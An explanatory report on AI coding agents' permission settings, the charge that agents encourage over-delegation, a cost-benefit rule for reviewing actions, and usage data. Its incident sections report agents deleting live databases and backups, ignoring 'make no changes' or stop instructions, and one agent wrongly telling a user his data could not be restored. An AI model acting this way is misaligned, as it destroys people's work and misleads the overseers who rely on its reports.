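# AI agent products built for engagement and excessive delegation by their users

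## Background: agents, permissions and the charge against them

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, editing files, sending messages or spending money. A chatbot without tools only returns text, so a person has to take any action. The user of an agent has to decide how much it may do before someone checks its work. Since 2025, some software developers have compared working with these products to playing a slot machine. The comparison has led to a broader charge that agents' unpredictable successes keep people prompting, and that people who keep prompting end up granting agents more freedom than they should.

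Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, which write and change software. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Stack Overflow survey in which 31% of developers reported using AI agents, and a smaller follow-up from April 2026 in which 59% did.

### One session, step by step

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. It usually runs in a terminal, a window where programmers type commands. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a session as a cycle of gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. If a programmer types "fix the failing tests", the agent runs the tests (small programs that check whether another program behaves as it should) to see which ones fail. It then reads the error messages, finds, reads and edits the relevant source files, and runs the tests again. Each step is a tool call, in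 which the model issues a request, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model uses the output to choose the next step. A long task can involve dozens of these calls in sequence.

When an agent reaches a step that its settings do not let it take alone, such as running an unfamiliar command, it stops and shows a permission prompt, a request for the user to approve or refuse that action. If the user refuses, the agent has to find another route or wait for instructions. Users can also interrupt the agent without waiting for a prompt. In Claude Code, the Escape key cancels whatever is running, and a correction typed while the agent is working takes effect before its next step.

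When the model judges the task complete, it reports back. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the example of a user who asks for a "like" button. The agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns code that should work, and the user then checks it by hand and writes the next prompt. A user who dislikes the result can describe what is wrong or run the same prompt again, since the same words can produce a different program the second time. The slot machine comparison refers to this outer cycle of prompting, waiting and looking at the result.

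The user therefore decides separately whether to allow an action and whether the finished work is good enough. Wu and colleagues call these action approval and code review, and they stress that diligence at one does not guarantee diligence at the other. A command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password, without leaving a trace in the finished code. A mistake in action approval can also be harder to undo than one in code review. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can rewind a bad edit, but it has no such copy of a remote database or a live website.

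### The range of permission settings

Every major coding agent lets the user choose how often it stops to ask for permission. Products have different names for these settings, but the settings range roughly from close user control to almost none.

| Setting | What goes ahead without asking the user | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Little beyond reading project files | Manual mode in Claude Code |
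| Allow rules | Commands the user has cleared in advance | A rule for `git status`, which only displays information |
| Accept edits | File changes and common file commands inside the project folder | "Accept edits" in Claude Code |
| Ask at the boundary | Routine work inside a fenced-off area | The `on-request` policy in OpenAI's Codex |
| Automated review | Whatever a reviewing model does not block | Auto mode in Claude Code |
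| Full auto-approve | Nearly everything | "Bypass permissions" in Claude Code, full access in Codex |

Allow rules vary widely in how much they permit. A rule for `git status` permits almost nothing. A rule that allows every command beginning with `python` lets the agent run any Python program it can write, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) treats such rules as equivalent in practice to permission to run any command. A user may have written one to stop a single recurring interruption.

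In plan mode, the agent explores the project and proposes a course of action, but does not change the source files until the user approves the plan. In Anthropic's version, the user also chooses on the approval screen whether to approve each edit or use automated review, in which a second model checks actions in the user's place. A single decision about the plan can therefore replace many later decisions about individual commands.

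The default setting also matters because it applies to anyone who never opens the menu. Claude Code used to start in Manual mode. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its main individual and team plans. Newer versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, with exceptions such as organizations that handle health records under special terms.

An agent's freedom depends on what it can reach as well as how often it must ask for permission. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a guide to the company's coding agent Codex, separates the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask, from the sandbox, a technical barrier that determines which files and networks its commands can reach. An agent that never asks but can write only inside one folder may have less freedom than one that asks now and then but can reach the whole machine. Counting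 permission prompts is therefore a poor way to compare products.

Users can also delegate parts of the outer cycle, in stages that Anthropic's guide to loops describes. In an ordinary session, the user can delegate checking by writing down how the agent should test its own work. With a goal-based loop, the user delegates the decision about when to stop, and a second model sends the agent back to work until it meets a stated condition or runs out of allowed turns. With a schedule, the user also delegates the decision about when to start. In the most independent arrangement, nobody writes the prompts in real time. For example, an hourly routine looks through a feedback channel for bug reports, fixes what it finds and replies to each report. *The Coming Loop* (Ronacher, 2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic describing his own work: "I have loops running that prompt Claude and figuring out what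 to do."

### The same choice outside programming

An email agent can draft a reply and wait, send without asking to people already in the address book, or send to anyone. A shopping agent might fill a basket and stop at payment, pay for anything under a set sum, or buy freely. The address book and the spending limit serve the same purpose as allow rules in a coding agent. An office agent that tidies a shared calendar also raises the question of how much it may do without asking, in this case to other people's appointments. Programmers have one advantage because their tools keep old versions of files, whereas nobody can take back an email once the recipient has read it.

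This choice is spreading beyond programmers. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on individual and team plans.

### Use, delegation and over-delegation

In this report, use means how often or how long someone works with an agent, while delegation means letting the agent decide and act. Warranted autonomy is the freedom to act that the agent's reliability, the stakes and the available safeguards justify. Over-delegation is giving the agent more freedom than that.

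Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", a branch being a parallel version of a project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on one laptop. A user who read the permission prompt for that command could have stopped it, whereas full auto-approve would have let the deletion go ahead. Whether auto-approve was over-delegation in such a case depends on facts such as whether the server had a backup and how often this agent misreads vague requests.

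Heavy use does not show that people delegate too much. Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 and reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool. One person could spend those hours reading every command before approving it. Another might spend ten minutes a week starting an unattended job with access to the company's bank account, and would be more likely to be delegating too much. Long hours can also do harm, such as to sleep, but that is a separate complaint and needs different evidence.

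People can also delegate too little. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic uses "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy models could handle and what they exercise in practice. On that view, people who loosen an agent's permissions would often be correcting for this gap.

### Positive and negative reinforcement

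The psychology behind the charge comes from research on reinforcement, the process by which a behaviour becomes more frequent because of what follows it. In positive reinforcement, something pleasant follows. For example, a cook tries a new dish, the guests praise it, and the cook makes it again. In negative reinforcement, something unpleasant stops. For example, a driver fastens the seat belt to silence the warning chime, and in time fastens it before the chime begins. "Negative" refers to the removal of something unpleasant, not to punishment, which makes a behaviour less frequent.

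Two kinds of reward can operate in one session with an agent. When a program suddenly works, the user is rewarded for writing the prompt that produced it. When the user switches off permission prompts, the reward is an end to the interruptions. Only the first resembles a slot machine, which pays out after an unpredictable number of plays (psychologists call this a variable-ratio schedule). A user could loosen every setting just to avoid being interrupted, without ever feeling a gambler's urge to keep playing.

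Approval fatigue is the decline in users' attention to permission prompts as the prompts repeat. A tired user may leave every prompt switched on but click "approve" without reading, so the settings look strict but no longer give the user control.

### Where the charge came from

The comparison with gambling began among enthusiasts. In 2025 Peter Steinberger, a developer who had sold his software company some years earlier, called agents "slot machines for programmers" in an interview retold in steipete.me's *Slot Machines for Programmers*. He meant it largely as praise. He advised trying again after a bad result, and put the productivity gain at twentyfold. *Just One More Prompt*, a talk he published as steipete, has a more worried tone. In it, Steinberger describes a "slot machine addiction", texting friends at four in the morning and finding them awake, and realizing that he had built an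 app partly to reach his agents from his phone. These worries are about hours and sleep, and the talk does not discuss permissions.

Cory Doctorow's *LLMs are slot-machines* (Pluralistic, 2025) relays a more critical version from an essay by the programmer Glyph, who argues that programmers remember an agent's successes better than its failures. If a job would take four hours by hand and an agent's faulty attempt comes right after ten minutes of fiddling, the programmer remembers saving three hours and fifty minutes. But there may have been dozens of ten-minute attempts before that one, adding up to six hours, and failures are too ordinary to remember. Doctorow also cites Reg Braithwaite's point that a vendor who charges for each prompt earns more from the appearance of progress than from solving the problem at once. *Some thoughts on LLM coding*, an essay by another developer on blog.dave.tf,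 directly links hit-and-miss results to the "variable reward schedule" of conditioning experiments.

The essays of early 2026 are darker. In *Agent Psychosis*, Armin Ronacher, a well-known open-source programmer who still calls agents a huge productivity boost, recalls two months of barely sleeping and of building tools that he then hardly used. He also describes people who let agents run unsupervised towards badly defined goals. Thomas (2026), in *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding*, quotes Ronacher's account and then turns to the makers, writing that slot machines and language models are both "explicitly engineered to maximize your psychological reaction". In March Mario Zechner, who created an agent framework, wrote that programmers had "given up all discipline and agency for a sort of addiction", a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*. By April the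 slot machine comparison had reached the trade press, in LeadDev's *The “just one more prompt” era is here* (2026).

These are mostly personal accounts by people who use agents far more than average. They show that the comparison seems accurate to some experienced users, but they don't show how many others share the experience.

### The charge in five links

Put together, the complaints make a chain of five claims. Each can be true while the next is false.

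1. **Success is unpredictable.** The same request sometimes yields a finished feature and sometimes a broken program, and the user cannot tell beforehand which it will be. That alone need not keep anyone at the keyboard, since people also abandon tools that work erratically.

2. **Unpredictability sustains use.** This is a causal claim: people keep prompting because of the uncertainty, where they might instead put up with it for results that are worth having on average. Even a user who is hooked in this way could go on reading every command before approving it.

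3. **Sustained use loosens permissions.** Here the time spent with an agent has to lead people to write allow rules or turn on auto-approve. They might have good reason to. Long practice teaches a user which tasks the agent handles well, and some users loosen the settings only after moving the work to a machine that holds nothing of value.

4. **The loosening exceeds what is warranted.** This claim needs a standard of warranted autonomy to measure against. If it holds, users may still have drifted into over-delegation by themselves, out of impatience with prompts or under pressure from an employer to produce more.

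5. **The maker designed or tuned the product to bring this about.** Now the claim concerns a company's conduct. One form of it is engagement optimization, which means choosing a product's features or a model's behaviour by how much they raise use or return visits. Braithwaite's remark about charging by the prompt supplies a possible motive. Thomas supplies a possible mechanism, the fine-tuning of models towards answers that people like. Whether a given company acted on such a motive, or used such a mechanism to loosen permissions, is a further question.

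The later claims can also hold without the earlier ones. A newcomer who turns on full auto-approve in the first hour may be over-delegating, and a company could tune a product for return visits while its users still approve every action by hand. The essays cover different parts of the chain. Steinberger and Glyph write about erratic success and the hours it takes up, Ronacher goes as far as unsupervised agents, and Thomas and Braithwaite discuss the rewards and the makers but not permissions.

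## Working out how much autonomy is warranted

A simple test of the fourth claim in the chain, that users loosen permissions too far, is to compare the effort of reviewing an action with the loss the review is likely to prevent.

### A rule for reviewing and for acting

Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, d the chance that a reviewer catches a harmful action, L the loss if one goes ahead, and c the cost of the review, which is mostly the reviewer's time. An action that nobody reviews has an expected loss of p × L. With review, the expected loss falls to p × (1 − d) × L, because the reviewer misses some harmful actions, and the review itself costs c. Review therefore pays when

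p × d × L > c

If an action fails this test, review is not worthwhile, but the action may still be too risky to take unreviewed. The agent should take it only if its value to the user exceeds its expected loss, p × L. Otherwise, the agent should wait until someone has made the action safer.

Suppose one action in 2,000 is harmful and causes a $5,000 loss. If reading a permission prompt takes ten seconds and the reader's time is worth $90 an hour, each review costs $0.25. The expected loss from an unreviewed action is $2.50. A careful reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions saves $2.25 of that. A reviewer who has mostly stopped reading and catches 5% saves $0.125, which is half of what the review costs.

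| Arrangement | Cost of review per action | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Careful review (d = 0.9) | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.50 |
| Tired review (d = 0.05) | $0.25 | $2.375 | $2.625 |
| No review, with a backup that cuts L to $100 | $0 | $0.05 | $0.05, plus the cost of the backup |

The tired reviewer does slightly worse than no reviewer, so switching the prompts off would be reasonable, but the expected loss would still be $2.50 per action. Approval fatigue can make prompts worthless without making the agent any safer to leave alone. With these figures, review costs more than it saves once the detection rate drops below 10%, so anyone who relies on prompts as a safeguard needs to know users' actual detection rate.

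The cost of review is also easy to underestimate. Ten seconds is about right for someone who is already watching the screen. If the prompt interrupts other work and the user needs five minutes to get back into it, c is $7.50, which is more than the $2.25 that even the careful reviewer saves.

An average value of p can hide large differences between actions. Suppose that 1,900 of every 2,000 actions only read files and do no harm, while the other 100 change a live system and go wrong one time in a hundred. The average is still one in 2,000. Reviewing everything costs $500, but reviewing only the risky 100 costs $25 and can catch just as many errors. How much autonomy is warranted therefore depends on the kind of action and the setting, and a single verdict on a whole product will usually be wrong for some of what it does.

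The rule also helps with the user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Suppose this vague request had a one in 50 chance of a harmful misreading. If the shared server had a backup that took an hour to restore, L was $90 and the expected loss was $1.80. A careful review would have saved $1.62 for 25 cents, so skipping it was mild over-delegation. Without a backup, the deletion might have destroyed two days' work by each of five colleagues, worth $7,200. The expected loss was then $144, and a careful review would still have left $14.40 of it. A tidier list of branches is hardly worth that much, so the agent should not have deleted anything until somebody had made a copy.

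### Reversibility, rare disasters and other people

The loss L depends heavily on whether anyone can undo the action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on nearly a million tool calls from agents that customers had built on the company's models. About 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. This figure is rough because Claude classified each call in isolation. Even at that rate, 300 actions would include two or three irreversible ones.

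Reversibility also depends on what the user has prepared. For example, deleting a file is permanent only if no copy exists. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or being open to attacks that would make them do so. Where the reports showed whether recovery was possible, 31% of cases were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% involved at least some permanent loss. People are probably more likely to report a permanent loss than a small one, so the share of permanent losses among all accidents may well be lower.

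Most agents can cause several kinds of harm, and p × L is a sum over all of them. Suppose each action an agent takes has a one in 2,000 chance of causing a $100 mess and a one in a million chance of causing a $5 million disaster. The mess adds 5 cents to the expected loss of each action and the disaster adds $5. About 99% of the expected loss comes from the disaster, which hardly any user will ever see.

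Averages also understate such a risk for anyone who could not survive the loss. A $5 million loss would bankrupt a small company, and the time saved on earlier actions would not undo the bankruptcy. People buy fire insurance for the same reason, even though the premiums exceed the average payout. A spending limit or a sandbox helps because it caps L, and people can set one without knowing p.

L should also include losses to other people. Suppose that $300 of the $5,000 loss falls on the user and $4,700 on customers whose records leak. If the user counts only the $300, careful review saves 13.5 cents an action, which is less than it costs, so the user has good reason to stop reviewing. If the user counts the full $5,000, review saves nine times what it costs.

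Whether the risk is fair depends on who bears it as well as on the total loss. The user saves time, while the customers bear most of the risk and did not agree to it. On a strict view, no saving to the user can justify such a risk, and any action that could harm outsiders needs a review or a technical barrier. The opposing view is that drivers also impose small risks on strangers, and society handles these through insurance and liability without asking each stranger for consent. That argument works best when the person who chose the setting has to pay for the damage.

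### What a clean record can show

Users rarely know how often an agent fails. They mostly have only their own experience to go on, which is weak evidence about rare failures. If one action in 2,000 is harmful, a user who has watched 300 actions has about an 86% chance of having seen no harmful ones. A clean record of that length therefore barely distinguishes this agent from one that never fails.

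To rule out a failure rate of one in 2,000 with 95% confidence, the user would need to see about 6,000 actions without a failure. An agent with that failure rate would have only a 5% chance of completing that many without one. As a rule of thumb, after n actions without a failure, the user can be 95% confident that the failure rate p is below 3/n. After 300 such actions, p could still be as high as 1%, which at $5,000 a failure means an expected loss of $50 an action.

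Even 6,000 clean actions are good evidence only if the agent and the kind of work stay the same. A new model may fail more or less often than the old one, and months of fixing tests are weak evidence of how an agent will handle changes to a live database. The record is also reliable only if the user notices each failure. In the reports Zhong and colleagues studied where it was known when the user noticed the damage, most users saw it at once, 10% found out later and 8% were still unaware. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong.

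A company with many users can estimate p much more easily, because it can quickly collect 6,000 comparable actions and check how they turned out. Someone judging a product can reasonably ask its maker for the failure rate for each type of action and the number of actions used to calculate it.

### How people learn from experience

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues studied how people treat rare events that they learn about through experience. They gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel a series of choices between two options, with real money at stake. Half of the students read the odds. The other half could press two on-screen buttons as often as they liked to see what each one paid, before choosing one for the draw that counted.

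One of these choices closely resembles the decision whether to review. The students could accept a sure loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Among those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by pressing the buttons. Only 25 students in each group faced this choice, but the differences went in the predicted direction in all six problems and averaged 36 percentage points.

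Much of the effect came from small samples. The median student pressed the buttons only 15 times before deciding, and 78% of the samples contained the rare event less often than its true odds implied. In the choice just described, all 12 students who had met the big loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recent draws also counted for more, and a rare event is unlikely to be among them. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

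Repeated choices show a similar pattern. In an earlier experiment by Barron and Erev, which Hertwig and colleagues describe, people chose again and again between a certain $3 and an 80% chance of $4, and learned the odds only from the results. They took the gamble 63% of the time. When other researchers described the same two options to people, 20% of people took the gamble. Those who learned from experience behaved as if the rare outcome, getting nothing, mattered less than it did to those who were given a description.

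The same thing seems to happen with safety devices. Yechiam, Erev and Barron described how, in the late 1990s, most buyers of new cars in Israel paid extra for a radio whose front panel could be detached to deter thieves. Within about two weeks, most had stopped detaching it. They had bought the protection after thinking about theft in general, but using it was a small daily chore that, like reading permission prompts, almost never had a visible benefit.

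Researchers disagree about why this happens. Fox and Hadar attribute the gap to sampling error, because people who draw only a few times often miss the rare event. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events even without sampling error. Publishing an agent's true failure rate should largely fix the problem if sampling error is the only cause, but it may not be enough if people also underweight rare events they have already experienced.

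These experiments used odds between one in five and one in 40, and a good agent may fail far less often than that. If so, the sampling problem is probably worse, because almost every user would be like a student who never drew the big loss.

A newer experiment with AI suggests a different conclusion. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people each do ten trials in each of three tasks (7,200 trials in total): spotting grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. In every trial, participants answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90%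 on pictures.

People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the formula for how far evidence should shift a belief from its starting point. A person whose evidence justified moving from 60% to 80% would typically have stopped near 70%. Beliefs also carried over between tasks, and someone who finished one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next one 3 to 4 points higher. These beliefs strongly predicted whether people let the AI answer.

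The researchers' standard for the second finding was that people should start each task afresh. That seems too strict, since an AI's performance on one task can be evidence about its performance on another. But here the carry-over was misleading, because the results on the AI's best task were not reliable evidence about its performance on the others.

Slow learning leads to too little delegation when a user starts out too sceptical. A programmer who gave up on an agent in 2024 and tries a much better one today may need a long run of good results before trusting it with routine edits. When a user starts out too confident, slow learning leads to too much delegation, because each failure lowers that confidence by less than it should. Carry-over from one kind of task to another can cause this overconfidence. If an agent's work on tests raises a user's confidence by 30 points, the user may start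 9 to 12 points more confident about database changes, where a mistake does far more damage.

Biswas and colleagues did not test rare failures, because even their best AI was wrong one time in ten. Their scale from 0 to 100 also could not capture the differences that matter most for agents. In the worked example, careful review is worthwhile until the failure rate falls below about one in 18,000. Agents that fail one time in 2,000 and one time in 20,000 would both round to 100% reliable, but only the first needs careful review.

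The two lines of research can both be right. A user may be slow to recognize that an agent handles ordinary edits well and also give too little weight to the small chance that it deletes a database. Such a user would check low-stakes actions too closely and high-stakes ones not closely enough. None of these experiments tested that combination on people using real agents.

### What has gone wrong in practice

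Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and come mostly from public bug trackers. Harm had occurred in 158 of them, another 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing any damage. Of the reports in the first two groups, 44% involved agents overwriting files, 39% deleting them, and 17% leaking secrets such as passwords. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on.

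The researchers sorted the causes into three groups, and a report could fall into more than one. The model was a cause in 168 reports, often because it pursued the wrong goal or did more than the user had asked. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", which is also the symbol for the user's home folder, and wiped that folder. The software around the model was a cause in 218 reports. Missing or inadequate user review was a cause in 105, including 80 where the user had turned on auto-approve and 31 where the permission prompt did not show what the command would do.

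In one of these cases, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The permission was reasonable for the first job, but the user delegated too much by leaving it in place afterward.

Two well-known incidents involved users who had asked for restraint. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By Lemkin's account, the agent deleted a live database although he had told it to make no changes, and then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts the other case, in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did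 not stop when she told it to.

Both users relied on an instruction where they needed a setting. Unlike a permission prompt, an instruction works only if the model follows it. Zhong and colleagues found 56 reports in which the model did not follow its instructions, either because it ignored them or because they dropped out of its working memory when the software shortened a long session. In the rule, an instruction may lower p, but it does not change d.

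Similar cases have continued through 2026:

- **April:** Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reported that an agent in Cursor erased a company's database in nine seconds. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, a post on a programmers' community site, names the company as PocketOS. By that account, the agent found a key to the company's cloud account in the code, used it to reach the database, and deleted the backups too.
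- **July:** According to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live system for a test system and destroyed its database. The developer had given it unlimited rights, and backups restored only part of the data.
- **September:** TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered a developer's allegation that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds.
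- **October:** An agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality show, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server.

Some users turn off permission prompts and plan to interrupt the agent if something looks wrong. They are unlikely to notice, understand and stop a deletion that takes nine seconds, so watching the agent has a detection rate close to zero for damage this fast. The PocketOS and July cases also show that a backup lowers L only if it is complete and the agent cannot reach it.

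None of this gives a failure rate. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by Cyera, which sells data security, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. To calculate p from that count, or from Zhong and colleagues' 158, one would need to know how many actions agents took over the same period and how many accidents nobody reported. Similarly, the 80 reports that involved auto-approve make up 28% of the total, but one can't tell whether auto-approve is dangerous without knowing what share of comparable work ran under it.

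The reports are more useful for estimating L than p, because they show how large a loss can get and why recovery fails. They also reveal routes to damage that a user might not think of, such as an access key left in the code. To estimate p, a user needs logs that include uneventful actions, or trials on a copy of the system where mistakes do no harm.

### The case that users delegate too little

Anthropic makes the main argument on the other side, that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning agents can handle more autonomy than they are given. The argument rests partly on how long agents run without stopping. In Claude Code, the median turn (the time from when the agent starts working until it stops) lasted about 45 seconds. Even at the 99.9th percentile, turns lasted only about 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. That increase did not jump when new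 models came out, which suggests that better models were not the only reason for it.

Anthropic compares these times with a test by METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic also found that Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of times a person stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 a session.

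As Anthropic acknowledges, the comparison with METR's figure is loose. The five hours are how long a person would need, while the 45 minutes are how long the agent ran, and an agent can do five hours of human work in much less time. METR's test also had no real-world consequences. The figures are also old, and newer models can do considerably more. Anthropic earns more when people use its agents more, which is a reason to check the argument but not to dismiss it.

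Under the decision rule, most of this evidence concerns the value of letting an agent work alone and is much less informative about p and L. A 50% success rate measures how often the job gets done, not how often an attempt damages something along the way. An attempt can succeed and still leak a password, while the user may lose only the time it takes to discard the result if an attempt fails inside a sandbox. The staff figures are better evidence, because people stepped in less while results improved. But they count completed tasks, so a rare disaster would hardly show up in them.

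For ordinary actions, though, the rule supports Anthropic's conclusion. Suppose an agent edits a file that has a saved copy, so a mistake would waste ten minutes of work, worth $15. At the same failure rate as before, carefully reviewing that edit saves less than one cent and costs 25 cents. A user who approves such edits one at a time is delegating too little, even if the agent fails 30 times as often. If only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, a large share of prompts may be for actions like this.

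The argument fails for an action such as deleting a live database. The loss may be thousands of dollars or far more, a careful review takes seconds, and a short record without errors is almost no evidence about the risk. More capable models weaken the case for review only to the extent that they lower the probability of an error, and neither longer turns nor harder tasks measure that probability.

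A user can delegate too little and too much at the same time, for example by approving every harmless edit by hand while the agent has a key to the company's database. An overall rise in autonomy could mean that users are skipping unnecessary approval prompts, or that they are handing over actions they ought to check. The difference depends on what kinds of actions agents now take without approval.

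## Measuring how much users hand over, and whether it grows

Ideally, researchers would count how often agents take consequential actions, such as deleting data on a live system, without anyone checking first. The main studies of agent use instead count things that are easier to log, each of which can rise or fall for reasons largely unrelated to delegation.

| Measure | What it records | What it leaves out |
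|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions on full auto-approve | How often users switch off permission prompts altogether | What the agent can reach, and whether the user is watching |
| Breadth of allow rules | Which commands go ahead without a prompt | How often the agent runs them, and whether a sandbox limits the damage |
| Time between human inputs | How long the agent works before a person responds | Waiting time, the agent's speed, and other agents running alongside |
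| Actions per prompt | How much work one instruction sets off | How precise the instruction was, and how risky the actions were |
| Interruptions per turn | How often users stop the agent while it works | Why they stopped it, and what they missed |

Time between inputs is easy to misread because an agent can be idle for much of it. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which draws on companies' Claude Code data, describes an agent that ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test. A faster model can also do the same work with the same freedom in half the time. The length of a single turn also doesn't account for other agents running at the same time. According to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's Codex, OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile of use ran about 71 hours of agent turns in an average day, which takes about three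 agents working around the clock.

Counting actions has a different problem, which is that the count varies with the user's expertise as well as with how much they delegate. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that one prompt led to about 10 actions on average. The average was about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions and about eight when the user made most of the decisions about how to carry out the work, so the count partly reflects who is in charge. But it was also higher for people whom Claude rated as experts in the task, at about 12, compared with five for novices. An expert who specifies the files, the method and the tests may have more control over 12 actions than a novice has over five.

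Frequent input from users doesn't guarantee attention either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people supervise agents, describes users who could keep prompting and approving actions while checking only whether the final result worked. It found no single behaviour that consistently indicated effective or ineffective oversight.

### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

The most detailed evidence on growth in delegation comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study. Users who had run fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so these users had chosen to turn on auto-approve.

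Interruptions rose with experience too. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%.

The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, fell somewhat after mid-January 2026, partly reversing its earlier growth. Nearly every percentile below the 99th had stayed fairly stable, so the growth involved a very small share of turns.

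These figures fit the view that people check less as they get used to the tool. Anthropic favours the explanation that experienced users stop approving each action beforehand and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. Its main evidence is the rise in interruptions, since people who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less.

That evidence is weaker than it looks. Users with permission prompts on can stop a bad action by refusing it, but once they turn the prompts off, they have to interrupt the agent instead. Some of the extra interruptions may therefore replace refusals, without users stepping in more often.

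Anthropic also plotted auto-approve and interruptions separately, so the figures don't show whether people interrupt during the sessions they auto-approve. Suppose experienced users never interrupted in the 40% of sessions they ran on auto-approve, but interrupted 15% of turns in the other 60%. If all sessions had the same number of turns, the overall interruption rate would be 9%, which would seem to show active monitoring even though users never interrupted the auto-approved sessions.

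Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, users had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the categories don't separate those from minor ones, such as corrections to the colour of a button.

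Data from agents that customers built on Anthropic's models somewhat supports the worry about oversight. People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, which explains the gap but doesn't make the complex work any safer. Both percentages are probably too high, because Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

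### Permission settings in the summer of 2026

Settings files show more directly what users allow. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. About 5% had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had allowed an interpreter such as Python, which permits nearly as much. If both figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, about 97% of users with a rule had a broad one. The share of users with a rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

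Sixty-two percent of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed.

The 62% is the least informative of these numbers. It groups people who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command with people who bypass every prompt, and anyone who has done either stays in the group permanently. The 25% is a better measure of current behaviour, although it counts sessions, so heavy users weigh more than occasional ones. It does not show a fall from the 40% in the February study, because the 40% applied only to very experienced users.

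The figures on broad rules are harder to explain as careful monitoring. A user who doesn't want to approve every run of one test script needs a rule for that script, not for every Python program the agent might write. A broad rule also stays in force after the job is finished, like the disabled deletion protection in the Cursor case. But the settings don't show what the agent could access, and a broad rule may be reasonable on a machine that holds nothing of value.

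### Logs from other sources

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check, using almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the sessions were from Claude Code. As in Anthropic's data, most turns were short and a few were very long, with a median Claude Code turn of about 20 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes.

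Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The rate was stable over calendar time, which doesn't contradict the rise Anthropic found, because Anthropic compared users with different amounts of experience.

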